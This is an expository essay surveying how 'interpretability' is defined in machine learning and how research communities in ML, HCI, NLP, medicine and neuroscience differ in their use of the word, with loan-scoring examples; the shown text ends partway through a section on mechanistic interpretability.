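# What "interpretable" means in machine learning, and why models of one class are not equally interpretable

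## What does it mean to call a model interpretable?

A machine learning model is, loosely, interpretable if people can understand it. Researchers care about interpretability most when a model's output helps to decide something serious, such as whether a bank grants a loan or which patients a hospital treats first. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) traces the idea to the regression formulas of Gauss and Legendre in the early nineteenth century and dates the recent boom in research to about 2015. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) reports that Google Scholar listed more than 20,000 related publications from the previous five years, but that there was little consensus on what the word means.

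### Models, parameters and model classes

A model is a formula that turns inputs into a prediction. A training algorithm sets the numbers in the formula, called parameters, by adjusting them until the predictions come close to the known outcomes of past cases. After training, the parameters stay fixed.

Loans are a convenient example because good data exist. FICO, the company behind the main US consumer credit score, released about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity credit lines for a public competition. Each has 23 inputs from credit-bureau records and a label showing whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, trained a model on these data to predict default.

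A model class is the set of all models of one form. "Linear model" names a class, while one formula with 23 particular weights is a model. The same loan decision takes a different shape in each of five common classes (the numbers are invented):

- A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results: take off 2 points per late payment, add 1 per year of credit history, approve anyone above 10.
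- A decision tree is a branching sequence of questions with a prediction at the end of each path: has the applicant used more than half of the credit limit, and if so, was there a late payment in the last year? Two yeses mean refusal.
- A rule list is a column of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits decides: if any payment is over 90 days late, refuse; otherwise, if debt is low, approve; otherwise, refuse.
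- A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per input: risk drops steeply over the first four years of credit history and hardly moves after that.
- A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, bending each sum with a nonlinear function on the way: debt goes into thousands of these sums together with everything else, and a probability of default comes out at the end.

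Real models can be about as short as these. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes a model for the FICO data that consists of two rules with three conditions each. Its accuracy is 72%, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. It is technically a rule set, because the order of the rules doesn't matter. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) uses a similar pair of rules with 71% accuracy, one of which approves anyone with low debt and no credit inquiries in the last two years.

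The GAM is probably the least familiar of the five, and Chen and colleagues' model contains a component that shows how one works. One of the 23 inputs is an "external risk estimate", on which a higher value means a safer borrower. The curve for it is a staircase with steps at 64, 71, 76 and 81. An applicant with a value of 33 lies below every step and collects 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799 points of risk. An applicant at 81 or higher gets only the last term, −1.094. Anyone can plot the staircase and see what this input does to the score, whatever the other inputs are. (The full model goes a step further than a plain GAM: it groups related inputs into subscales and then combines the subscale scores.)

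The classes overlap. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that linear models are a special case of GAMs, that every rule list is a one-sided decision tree, and that turning each path of a tree into a rule produces a rule list. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) defines the final "otherwise" of a rule list as a default rule whose condition is always true, so every applicant gets an answer.

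### What people hope to gain

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the machine-learning literature to find out what researchers meant by "interpretable". He distinguished what people hope to gain from an interpretable model, which he calls desiderata, from the properties of a model that are supposed to provide it. He found that the desiderata have something in common.

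Researchers train a model towards one measurable goal, usually the smallest possible error, and then score it on held-back cases using only its predictions and the true outcomes. Someone who sees a good score and still asks to understand the model presumably wants something that the score leaves out. Lipton gives the example of a hiring algorithm. An employer wants productive staff and also wants the hiring to be legal and ethical, but ethics is very hard to write as a function that an algorithm could maximise. People then use interpretation to protect the goals that they couldn't put into the training objective.

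Trust is the first desideratum on his list and the vaguest. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, a good test score should be enough, and interpretability would add nothing. It could also mean confidence that the model serves the real goal. A police department might believe a model's crime forecasts and still doubt that the model accounts for racial bias in the arrest records behind them, or for the effect of its own forecasts when they lead the department to send more officers to the same streets. Or trust could mean willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong. If it fails only where people fail too, nothing is lost by relying on it. Rudin and colleagues add a caution that applies to all three meanings: an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and they may well decide not to.

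Causality, as a goal of interpretability, is the hope of learning from a model how the world works. A simple regression might show a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, or between thalidomide and birth defects, and give scientists a hypothesis to test. But the regression shows only an association, and an unmeasured third factor could cause both.

Lipton uses "transferability" to mean that a model keeps working when conditions change. His main example is a model, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, apparently because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might withdraw the care that had kept their risk low. FICO trains its credit-scoring models by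 logistic regression, a linear model whose sum is converted into a probability, and names interpretability as a reason for the choice. But credit scores have a related weakness, because borrowers can improve their debt ratio just by asking for a higher credit limit and spending the same as before.

The fourth desideratum, informativeness, covers models that advise a person instead of deciding. Lipton gives the analogy of a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, she has little to combine with what she already knows. A diagnostic model that points the doctor to similar past cases is more informative, even if nobody can see how the model works inside.

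The last goal is fair and ethical decision-making. US courts use predictions of reoffending to decide whom to detain, but the accuracy of those predictions doesn't show whether they discriminate by race. Lipton also discusses the "right to explanation" in European Union regulation. He argues that an explanation is useful to the person affected only if its claims are falsifiable and the decision can be changed if they prove false.

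The common thread fits most of this list well. It fits worst with one reading of trust that Lipton mentions, in which a person feels more at ease with a model they understand and the understanding serves no further purpose.

### Which properties are supposed to provide it

Lipton divides the properties of interpretable models into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works, and he considers it for the whole model, its parts and the training algorithm. Post-hoc explanation covers anything else people can learn from a model after training.

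A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. Rudin and colleagues reproduce an example, a scoring system for sleep apnoea that a doctor can use without a computer. It gives 4 points for an age of 60 or over, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 for at least 40, and it subtracts 6 for women. A patient who scores above 1 should go for a diagnostic test. A woman of 65 with hypertension and a body mass index of 27 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so she should have the test.

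Even this property has two versions, because a large model may need little work per prediction. A full decision tree ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions, but each applicant answers only ten. Following one loan decision through the tree takes a minute, while holding the whole tree in mind is much harder. Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity within a few orders of magnitude.

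Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning that a person can grasp, as when a node in a medical decision tree corresponds to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Unlike simulatability, it doesn't require anyone to take in the whole model at once, but it rules out even small models if their inputs are anonymous or heavily processed. A linear model can therefore lack simulatability because it has too many inputs, or decomposability because they are obscure. Lipton also warns that readable weights can mislead, since the weight on flu vaccination can switch sign depending on which other inputs the model includes.

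Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure and does not affect whether a person could follow the formula that training produces. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training reaches a unique solution, even on data that nobody has seen yet, which is reassuring for a bank that retrains its model automatically every month. Neural networks have no comparable guarantee. Their training methods work well in practice, but Lipton wrote that nobody could promise in advance that they would work on a new problem.

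Post-hoc explanations give reasons for a model's output without showing how the model works. A system might report that it classed a tumour as malignant because the tumour resembles certain earlier ones. For images, a saliency map highlights the regions where a change would most affect the output. Lipton observes that human decisions are interpretable only in this sense, since people explain their choices without access to the processes in their brains. These explanations can mislead. Admissions officers have cited "leadership" to explain decisions that were in fact discriminatory, and an algorithm tuned to please its audience could produce equally plausible and misleading reasons. In the 2018 journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton adds that researchers have avoided the question of what makes such an explanation correct, sometimes by asking people which one they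 like.

Two post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, are common in this literature. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. If a model predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as counting towards flu and the absence of fatigue as counting against it.

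*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction among the inputs. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. Each input's share is the change in the expected prediction when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs' values could become known.

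Researchers disagree about whether post-hoc explanation counts as interpretability. Lipton considers it one form of interpretability, and Molnar and colleagues treat "Explainable AI" as another name for the same field. Rudin and colleagues object strongly. They reserve "interpretable" for a model whose own reasoning people can follow, and use "explainable" for describing an opaque model from outside. They compare such a description to an estate agent who says that a price depends on the roof and the back garden but doesn't say how. They also argue that an explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly could replace it, so any explanation that people still need alongside the model must be wrong somewhere. This argument applies well to LIME, which approximates the model with a simpler one. It is weaker against SHAP, because in SHAP's ideal version the inputs' shares add up exactly to the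 prediction, although those shares still don't show how the model combined the inputs.

### A definition and three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person or to put it "in understandable terms". This definition is broad enough to cover every property on Lipton's list except perhaps algorithmic transparency. It also depends mostly on the word "explain", and they admit that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. So they ask when people need an explanation, and then how a researcher could test whether a given explanation works.

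Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when the statement of the problem is incomplete, which is close to Lipton's common thread. A lender may want "fair" loan approvals but find fairness too abstract to encode, or a clinical system may be designed to lower cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty that engineers can quantify and reason with, such as uncertainty about a missile's position. They also think many systems need no explanation. Errors in serving advertisements have no serious consequences, and aircraft collision avoidance has been studied and used for so long that people rely on it without an explanation.

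For the second question they propose three levels of evaluation.

Application-grounded evaluation tests a model with real users doing the real task. If a model is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, the researcher measures whether doctors diagnose patients better with its help. Doshi-Velez and Kim want this compared with a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. Such experiments give the strongest evidence but cost the most, because experts are expensive and have little time.

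Human-grounded evaluation replaces the experts with lay people and the task with a simpler one that keeps its essence. The researcher might show participants two explanations and ask which is better. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In a counterfactual task, they might look for a change that would get a refused loan application approved. FICO's competition used forward simulation, but with specialists. According to *AI Explainability 360*, data scientists who knew the field saw each entry's explanations, but not its predictions, and had to predict the output. The model with two rules got the highest score, which isn't very surprising, since two rules are easy to apply.

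Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a proxy measure instead of experiments with people. The researcher picks a countable property, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model, and treats a lower count as a sign of a more interpretable model. This takes little time or money, and anyone can repeat it. But the measure is useful only to the extent that it tracks human understanding, and Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this kind of evaluation mainly when experiments with people have already confirmed that link. They also accept it for methods at an early stage, or where experiments on people would be unethical. Their general rule is that the evaluation should match the claim, so a researcher who says that a model helps loan officers should test it on something close to loan officers' work.

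### Two problems

Interpretability has several meanings. Lipton complained that conference papers used the term in a quasi-mathematical way even though it had no agreed meaning. Four years later, Molnar and colleagues still listed the lack of a definition among the field's open challenges. If a bank announces that its loan model is interpretable, it might mean that a clerk can compute the score by hand, that every input has a plain-language name, that retraining always produces the same formula, or only that refused applicants get a letter giving reasons. Evidence for one of these claims need not support another.

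The other problem is that researchers tend to apply the word to a whole class of models, while a bank runs one model. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that a researcher usually declares some class interpretable, such as sparse linear models or rule lists, and then presents an algorithm that finds the best model within it. Lipton denies that any of these classes is interpretable by nature. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask, "Are all models in all defined-to-be-interpretable model classes equally interpretable?" They thought that nobody could answer this as long as researchers relied on knowing interpretability when they saw it.

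## Do research communities use the word differently?

Since 2017, several groups of researchers have studied this question by counting words in conference proceedings, mapping citations, sorting papers by method, interviewing people who work with models, and breaking published definitions into parts. The results suggest that communities do differ, but they can differ in three ways that are easy to confuse. Two communities might use different words for one idea, use one word for different ideas, or agree on words and meanings but want to find out different things about a model.

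Most of these studies look at "explainability" as well as "interpretability", because authors often use the words together. Many also use "explainable AI", or XAI, as the name of the whole field.

### Different words for one idea

The clearest difference is between machine learning and human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems. According to *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024), machine-learning researchers settled on "explainability" and "interpretability", while HCI researchers prefer "intelligibility". *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2018) connects the HCI term to Bellotti and Edwards, who wrote about devices that sense their surroundings. They wanted such a device to show its users what information it has, how it got that information and what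 it is doing with it. An intelligible thermostat, for example, might display that it has turned the heating down because its motion sensor has detected nobody for an hour.

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* describes the two communities as pursuing the same goal, AI that people can understand, and sometimes talking past each other without realising it. This is an informed observation rather than a measurement. The difference is one of focus as well as vocabulary. Bellotti and Edwards' definition concerns what users get to know, whereas "explainability" emphasises how a model gets from input to output.

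Even people in the same fairly narrow field can disagree about whether "explainability" and "interpretability" mean the same thing. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on explaining models in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Ten worked in industry and five at universities. Asked to define the two terms and say how they differ, seven said they were interchangeable, and the others drew a clear distinction.

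The sample is small, and the researchers warn against generalising from its percentages. They contacted 94 experts, of whom 14 agreed to take part, and found the last interviewee through a referral. The split between industry and academia is a little unclear, because the limitations section counts nine practitioners and six people from research institutions. This may be because one of the data scientists works at a research and development lab. The interviewees also received the questions in advance, and asking people to differentiate two words encourages them to come up with a difference, so seven out of 15 may understate how many people use the words interchangeably in everyday work.

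Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, looked at written definitions instead. They reviewed 100 publications, containing 121 user studies, on systems such as search engines and recommendation services, and counted the keywords in the definitions of "XAI", "explanation" and "explainability". "System", "decision", "model", "understand" and "user" were common in the definitions of all three terms. "Interpretable" appeared five times in definitions of XAI and three times in definitions of explainability, so some authors defined one disputed word using another.

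The three groups of definitions differed. Definitions of "explanation" were mostly about content, with words such as "recommendation" (10 times), "reason" (6) and "justification" (3). Definitions of XAI more often included goals, such as "transparency" (8) or "trust" (4). "AI" appeared 45 times in the definitions of XAI and never among the keywords for "explanation". Zhang and colleagues suggest that explanation is an older concept that doesn't need to be tied to AI. That is plausible, but it would also be hard to define explainable AI without using the term "AI".

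This review is less informative about the word "interpretability" than it looks. Zhang and colleagues didn't group definitions of it separately, and they added it as a search term only in a smaller second search, which contributed 100 of their 1,491 candidate papers. They also included only studies with real users, so it's unsurprising that so many definitions mention users.

### Communities that seldom read one another

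People can use different words for the same idea for a long time if they don't read each other's papers. Abdul and colleagues tested this by building a citation network. They started with 104 papers they knew were important, added 261 from a keyword search, and removed the irrelevant ones, which left 289 core papers. They then used Google Scholar to find 12,412 papers that cite at least one of the core papers.

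Papers on roughly the same topic use many different terms. To find them, the researchers had to run a keyword search for variants of "intelligible", "interpretable", "transparency", "glass box", "black box", "scrutable", "counterfactuals" and "explainable". They then had to throw out papers that used the same words for something else. In networking, for instance, "location transparency" means that a user doesn't need to know where a resource is stored, and in education "self-explanation" is something students do.

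In the resulting map, two core papers are close together if many later papers cite both. Abdul and colleagues identified 28 clusters by eye and sorted them into nine research communities. Work on recommendation systems, software agents and context-aware devices was close together, while recent work on algorithmic fairness and on interpretable classifiers had mostly developed on its own. Abdul and colleagues conclude that research on explainable systems in AI and machine learning is "relatively isolated" from such research in HCI.

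The recent literature on interpretable machine learning also isn't well connected to older work on explanation in AI. In the late 1970s and 1980s, researchers built explanations into expert systems, programs that used hand-written rules to reason, often about medical decisions. Later researchers worked on explaining other kinds of AI system, such as Bayesian networks.

As a check, Abdul and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm on the network and got a modularity of 0.707. Modularity compares the share of links that fall inside clusters with the share expected if links were random. A score of 0 means no more than chance and the maximum is 1, so 0.707 indicates strong separation. But the way they built the network probably accounts for part of that score, because a paper that cites only one core paper adds a link inside a cluster and can't connect two clusters. They also included core papers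 on animation and on learning to use complicated software because they suspected a connection, but those clusters were far from the centre of the map.

*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) covers a larger and more recent collection of papers and suggests that the communities are less isolated. Jacovi gathered 5,199 papers published up to the end of 2022 through keyword searches, existing reading lists and citations. He too describes communities in many fields that don't often interact or share venues. But he found that the share of papers with authors from at least two fields had grown, excluding 2016 as an outlier, and that citations between fields had also increased. The two studies use different methods, so their results aren't directly comparable. The communities may have been as isolated as Abdul and colleagues thought in 2018 and have become less so since.

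Citations between fields can still be superficial. In Jacovi's collection, 44% of computer scientists' citations of law papers are to one paper, "Accountable Algorithms". Ten works receive 32% of their citations of philosophy, and philosophers who write about XAI mostly rely on different philosophy papers. Computer scientists also cite psychologists' work on XAI more often than psychologists cite theirs, while medical researchers cite computer scientists more often than computer scientists cite them.

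Jacovi says that his collection is biased towards computer science, influential papers and papers that use his keywords. The keyword bias matters most here because his list contains "interpretability" and "explainability" but not "intelligibility". The HCI papers with the most distinctive vocabulary are therefore among those he was most likely to miss.

Researchers can cite the same paper and still mean different things by "interpretability". For example, researchers in NLP, HCI and general AI all quote Lipton's complaint that the word has no agreed meaning, and several of them go on to define it in incompatible ways.

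### One word for different ideas

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, set out to quantify Lipton's complaint. They searched for the strings "explain", "interpret" and "compreh" in the 2007 to 2016 proceedings of NIPS (machine learning, since renamed NeurIPS), ACL (computational linguistics), ICCV and ECCV (computer vision) and COGSCI (cognitive science). They normalised the counts to compare years and conferences.

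"Explain" appeared much more often at COGSCI than anywhere else, and the other two strings followed a similar pattern. Doran and colleagues point out that the purpose of cognitive science is to explain the mind, so the higher frequency doesn't show that cognitive scientists care more about explaining models.

Doran and colleagues identified words that were unusually frequent within a 20-word window around each mention of an explanation term. At COGSCI these included "participant", "task" and "effect", which are common in descriptions of experiments on people. At the other conferences they included "model" and words for the field's data. ACL papers often had "features", "examples" and "words" near the term, which could mean that ACL researchers explain a model by pointing to particular inputs. NIPS papers had "methods", "algorithms" and "results", which could mean that researchers there were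 more concerned with how a system turns inputs into outputs. The computer vision papers fell somewhere in between, with "images", "features" and "objects" but also "using".

Doran and colleagues take this as a sign that authors sometimes want to find out how a system works internally and sometimes want to relate one output to the input that produced it. That would be a real difference in meaning, and it resembles Lipton's contrast between transparency and post-hoc explanation.

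The evidence for these differences is thin. The researchers judged them from word clouds and report no statistical comparison. Nearly every computer vision paper is about images, so "images" would turn up near almost any common verb. A better test would compare the words near "explain" with those near a neutral word such as "show". The search strings are also crude, since "compreh" matches "comprehensive experiments" and "interpret" matches "interpreter". The abstract describes a corpus of paper titles, but the method section describes a corpus of proceedings. Proceedings seem more likely, as few titles are long enough for a 20-word window. Above all, counting substrings shows how often people use a word and which words appear near it, but not how they would define it.

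Ten of the 15 people whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed associated interpretability with understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of its output in a particular case. The same number associated explainability with explaining an output or decision, regardless of what happens inside the model. They tended to describe explainability as being about why a model made a specific prediction, and as something for the end user. Seven of the 15 had called the terms interchangeable, so at least two of those seven must also have linked interpretability to inner workings. Perhaps they meant that the words are interchangeable in conversation but not in a technical discussion.

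But "inner workings" can mean several things. One interviewee gave the example of understanding how a model's weights are updated. That happens during training, so it is closest to what Lipton calls algorithmic transparency. A doctor who adds up the points of a sleep apnoea score understands a model's inner workings in another sense, which Lipton calls simulatability. Many NLP researchers also use "interpretability" for the study of individual neurons in networks far too large for anyone to follow by hand. Rudin and colleagues would probably object to that use. All of these people could agree that interpretability is about inner workings and still disagree about which models are interpretable.

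Dhaini and colleagues also noticed that practitioners used simpler and more consistent terms than the researchers did. With only five or six researchers, this is little more than an impression. If it holds up, some of the disagreement is among researchers themselves, and you can't always tell what someone means from the community they belong to.

Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, report that NLP authors mostly treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, while many authors in the XAI literature separate them, much as Rudin and colleagues do. Describing a large neural network as "interpretable" is therefore unremarkable to the first group and close to a contradiction for part of the second. Calderon and Reichart base this comparison of the two fields on their reading of the literature and give no count.

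The most systematic attempt to compare definitions is *Formalising Explainability and Interpretability*, a 2026 preprint by Pieri, Baryannis and Papadakis. They reviewed published definitions of both terms and split each definition into semantic units, the smallest pieces that carry meaning by themselves. They then sorted the recurring units under four headings: the AI system, the human user, the interaction between them, and the context.

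The full list of pieces leaves a lot of room for disagreement. For the AI system alone, it has separate entries for a model's inner workings, its mapping from inputs to outputs, its parameters and its learning algorithm. The entries for the human user cover mental models, background knowledge and preferences, and those for the context include time pressure and what is at stake. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, with its "understandable terms", would draw mainly on the user and the interaction. Lipton's simulatability would draw on the system's inputs and parameters and, to a lesser extent, the time available, so a model could satisfy either definition without satisfying the other.

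*Formalising Explainability and Interpretability* concludes that the two terms can't be cleanly separated. Their definitions overlap, and they vary in how formal and specific they are, whether what they describe can be measured, and how much they depend on the user, the domain and the context. The abstract doesn't quantify the overlap. The conclusion is consistent with the interviews, where people also gave the two words different emphases but didn't agree that they were different concepts. However, this finding is about the two terms, and it leaves open whether definitions from medicine, for example, differ from those in machine learning.

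### Different aims

Communities can also share a definition but use it for different purposes. For their main study, Calderon and Reichart searched for papers on the interpretability of language-processing models and retrieved 14,676. They used a large language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to select the relevant papers based on titles and abstracts. This left 2,009 papers, 1,495 from NLP (including the rest of computer science) and 514 from other fields. They used the same model to label each paper's field, its method and several properties of that method, labelling every paper three times and taking the majority answer.

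One of the properties was scope. A local explanation is about a single case, such as why a model flagged one patient's notes. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all of its data. Calderon and Reichart report these shares by field:

| Field | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| NLP | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| All fields outside NLP and computer science | 61.7% | 38.3% |
| Healthcare (medicine and psychology) | 66.5% | 33.5% |
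| Social sciences, economics and education | 57.7% | 42.3% |
| Neuroscience | 25.0% | 75.0% |

Neuroscience differs most from the other fields, which are fairly similar to one another. Healthcare papers lean towards local explanations, presumably because patients and therapists care about individual decisions, but the gap between healthcare and NLP is only about nine percentage points.

The neuroscience result is explained by a method called probing, which 64% of the neuroscience papers use. A researcher feeds sentences into a trained language model and records the numbers it computes internally. The researcher then trains a second model, usually a simple one, to predict some property from those numbers, such as whether a word is a noun. If the predictions are good, the numbers contain information about that property, although the language model may not use it. Neuroscientists use such methods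 to align a model's internal numbers with recordings of brain activity. They use the language model as a tool, and their ultimate aim is to understand the brain.

The two neuroscience figures are less independent than they look. Gemini often returned "unknown" when it could not determine from an abstract whether a method was local or global. Calderon and Reichart filled these gaps by type of method, such as counting probing as global and methods that score the importance of each input as local. So a high share of probing raises the share of global explanations. The neuroscience group is also small. Only 32 papers outside NLP used probing, so if 64% of the neuroscience papers did, there are at most about 50 neuroscience papers.

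To check the labels, one of the researchers annotated 100 randomly chosen papers by hand. Of the papers Gemini had labeled relevant, 96% were. The researcher's labels matched Gemini's on method for 92% of papers but on scope for only 81%, or 92% excluding disagreements in which one label was "unknown". Given these error rates, the difference between neuroscience and the other fields is probably real, but the difference between healthcare and NLP could easily be smaller or larger than the table shows.

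NLP researchers also study the inside of models more often than researchers in other fields do. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network's internal components do, such as single neurons or groups of them. It accounts for 167 of the 1,495 NLP papers (11%) and only nine of the 514 papers from other fields (2%). Researchers outside NLP more often use LIME and SHAP, which don't require access to a model's internals and account for about 10% of papers there, compared with 4% in NLP. Calderon and Reichart infer that people who don't develop models are less interested in their internals.

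That may be right, but the methods a field uses are only indirect evidence of what its members mean by "interpretability". Calderon and Reichart also offer a second reason: LIME and SHAP come in well-documented software packages that are easy to apply. They think that many researchers outside NLP choose a method because it is familiar, whether or not it suits their needs. A hospital researcher may believe that real interpretability would require a simpler model, but still use SHAP because it takes only an afternoon to apply.

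Methods can also change much faster than meanings are likely to. Among papers from 2023 and 2024 outside NLP, 49% of those that used a large language model relied on explanations written in ordinary language, compared with 6% of those that didn't. So many researchers probably hadn't changed their minds about what interpretability is. Written explanations became the easiest method available because a chatbot will produce one when asked.

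The study's design also limits what it could find. Calderon and Reichart counted as an interpretability method any approach that extracts insights into a mechanism of a language-processing system. They chose this broad definition so that they could compare fields with very different needs. But because they applied it to every paper, the data can't show whether the researchers who wrote those papers would have accepted it. The study is good evidence that fields do different things under the heading of interpretability, but it doesn't show much about whether they define the word differently.

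Of the three kinds of difference, the difference in aims is therefore the best documented between communities, at least for neuroscience. The interviews did find different meanings of the same word, but within a single field, and the only direct comparison of fields rests on word clouds. Each kind of difference needs its own remedy. A machine-learning researcher could learn from a glossary to search for "intelligibility" as well. Two authors who mean different things by "interpretable" would each have to write down their definition. Neither step would help a doctor who wants to know why a model flagged one patient and a neuroscientist who wants to compare the same model with a brain, because they could agree on every word and still need different things from the model.

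## How can one model be interpretable to one community and not to another?

People who ask whether a model is interpretable usually have a purpose in mind. A bank may need to defend a refusal, and a neuroscientist may want to test a theory of vision. In *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, Zhou and Danks (2020) argue that the definition should take such purposes into account. They use "intelligible" to cover interpretable, explainable and understandable. They call a model intelligible to a particular person if that person can learn enough about it to reach their goals, so the term does not describe a model or model class in isolation.

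If that is right, two communities could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is interpretable, because they may want to understand different things or have different standards for success.

### Readable models and usable systems

Designers of simple predictive models want people to be able to check a model directly before it is used for important decisions. Rudin and colleagues, who are among them, define an interpretable model as one that meets domain-specific constraints, which make it easier for people to understand. For loans, the constraint might be a limit on the number of rules. These designers aim for a model that people can read in full and that predicts about as well as an opaque one. The two-rule model for the FICO data comes close to this goal.

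HCI researchers focus on the user and judge success by whether people use the system better. A thermostat that shows people what information it has and what it is doing meets Bellotti and Edwards' standard, even if it doesn't display a formula.

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) summarises a distinction that Kulesza and colleagues drew between functional and structural mental models. Someone with a functional model of a lamp knows that flipping the switch turns it on. Someone with a structural model knows that the switch closes a circuit and that the current heats the filament. The functional model is enough to use the lamp but not to repair it. Similarly, if the users of a large neural network know what it does and when to rely on it but can't say how it works, an HCI researcher could call it intelligible, while a designer of simple models would not.

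A model can also be completely open and still be hard to understand. Anyone could read all 1,023 questions in the decision tree, but few people would understand it as a whole. Sokol and Flach use trees of different sizes to distinguish transparency from explainability. Both make a model less opaque, but in their terminology only explainability leads to understanding. Designers of simple models would also reject the huge tree, because of its size. They would be more likely to disagree with HCI researchers about a short formula that its users consistently misapply.

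### Medicine and neuroscience

In *What is Interpretability?*, written with medical AI in mind, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that neural networks are explainable because four familiar accounts of explanation apply to them as they would to any scientific phenomenon. But an explanation can be too complicated to use. In their theory, a person interprets an explanation by turning it into a more understandable one. A diagnostic network with millions of parameters would then be interpretable if someone could turn an account of its calculations into one that a doctor can follow, though Rudin and colleagues would still call it a black box.

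The three work in philosophy of science and cancer research, and their theory is a proposal about what "interpretable" should mean, not a description of how doctors use the word. A doctor's own test would probably be whether the model helps them diagnose and treat patients better, which is what Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded evaluation measures.

Doctors need more from an explanation when choosing a treatment than when making a diagnosis. Zhou and Danks point out that a change in a symptom can change a model's diagnosis even though treating the symptom won't cure the disease. For example, if a patient with pneumonia takes paracetamol, the model may receive a normal temperature and stop predicting pneumonia, even though the infection is still there. An explanation that lists fever as the main reason for the diagnosis describes the model accurately but is a poor guide to treatment.

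Neuroscientists may call an artificial network uninterpretable even though they can inspect every number inside it, which they'll never be able to do with a brain. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022) explain in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience* that AI researchers want to know how a network's components contribute to its output, while neuroscientists need "explicit alignment between model components and neuroscientific constructs", such as particular brain areas, or phenomena like feedback from higher areas to lower ones.

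AI researchers and neuroscientists can use the same technique and reach different conclusions about whether a model is interpretable. In feature visualisation, a researcher searches for the image that most strongly activates some part of a network. If the image for one unit is full of curved edges, an AI researcher has learned something about how the network classifies pictures. A neuroscientist still has to find out whether anything in the visual system corresponds to that unit. Kar and colleagues say that without such alignment, some features will remain uninterpretable to neuroscientists.

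*Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain* similarly requires anyone who wants to explain the brain with a network to show, at a minimum, that the network's operations and parameters relate to operations in the brain. Otherwise they have only replaced one black box with another. The paper also defends simple diagrams of mental processes, which can improve understanding even when they predict the data badly, whereas a lender could hardly accept a model that predicts badly.

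*Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) applies the idea to networks that turn recordings of brain activity into speech. Such a network might work in a brain-like way, or it might reach the right answers through shortcuts that no brain uses, and researchers can't tell which from its accuracy. For this purpose, an interpretability experiment succeeds if it can distinguish the two.

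So a network too large for anyone to follow could be interpretable to a neuroscientist if its layers match known stages of processing in the brain. By this standard, the two-rule loan model is not interpretable to anyone, because it has no parts that anyone would want to match with a brain.

### Mechanistic interpretability and AI safety

Mechanistic interpretability borrows some of this outlook from neuroscience. The Transmitter's *Trading places* contrasts it with older work on questions such as why a system denied one person a loan but not another. Mechanistic researchers look for relationships between the computing elements inside the system, much as neuroscientists map the wiring of a brain.

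According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which dominated research on image models at the time. A group at the AI company Anthropic gave the first explicit definition a year later. They wanted to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers", the type of neural network behind today's language models, and compared this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

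Their best-known early result illustrates what they count as success. Given the letters A, B, A, B, A, a language model predicts B. Researchers traced this prediction to components called induction heads, which find an earlier A and pass on information about whatever came after it. This explanation is a causal claim about the network, which researchers can test by altering those components and checking whether the prediction changes.

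But "mechanistic" has spread well beyond such claims. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses:

- The narrow technical use requires a causal account of how intermediate steps inside the network lead from input to output.
- The broad technical use covers any description of a model's internals.
- The narrow cultural use covers whatever members of the mechanistic community produce.
- The broad cultural use covers all research on interpreting AI models, and language models in particular.

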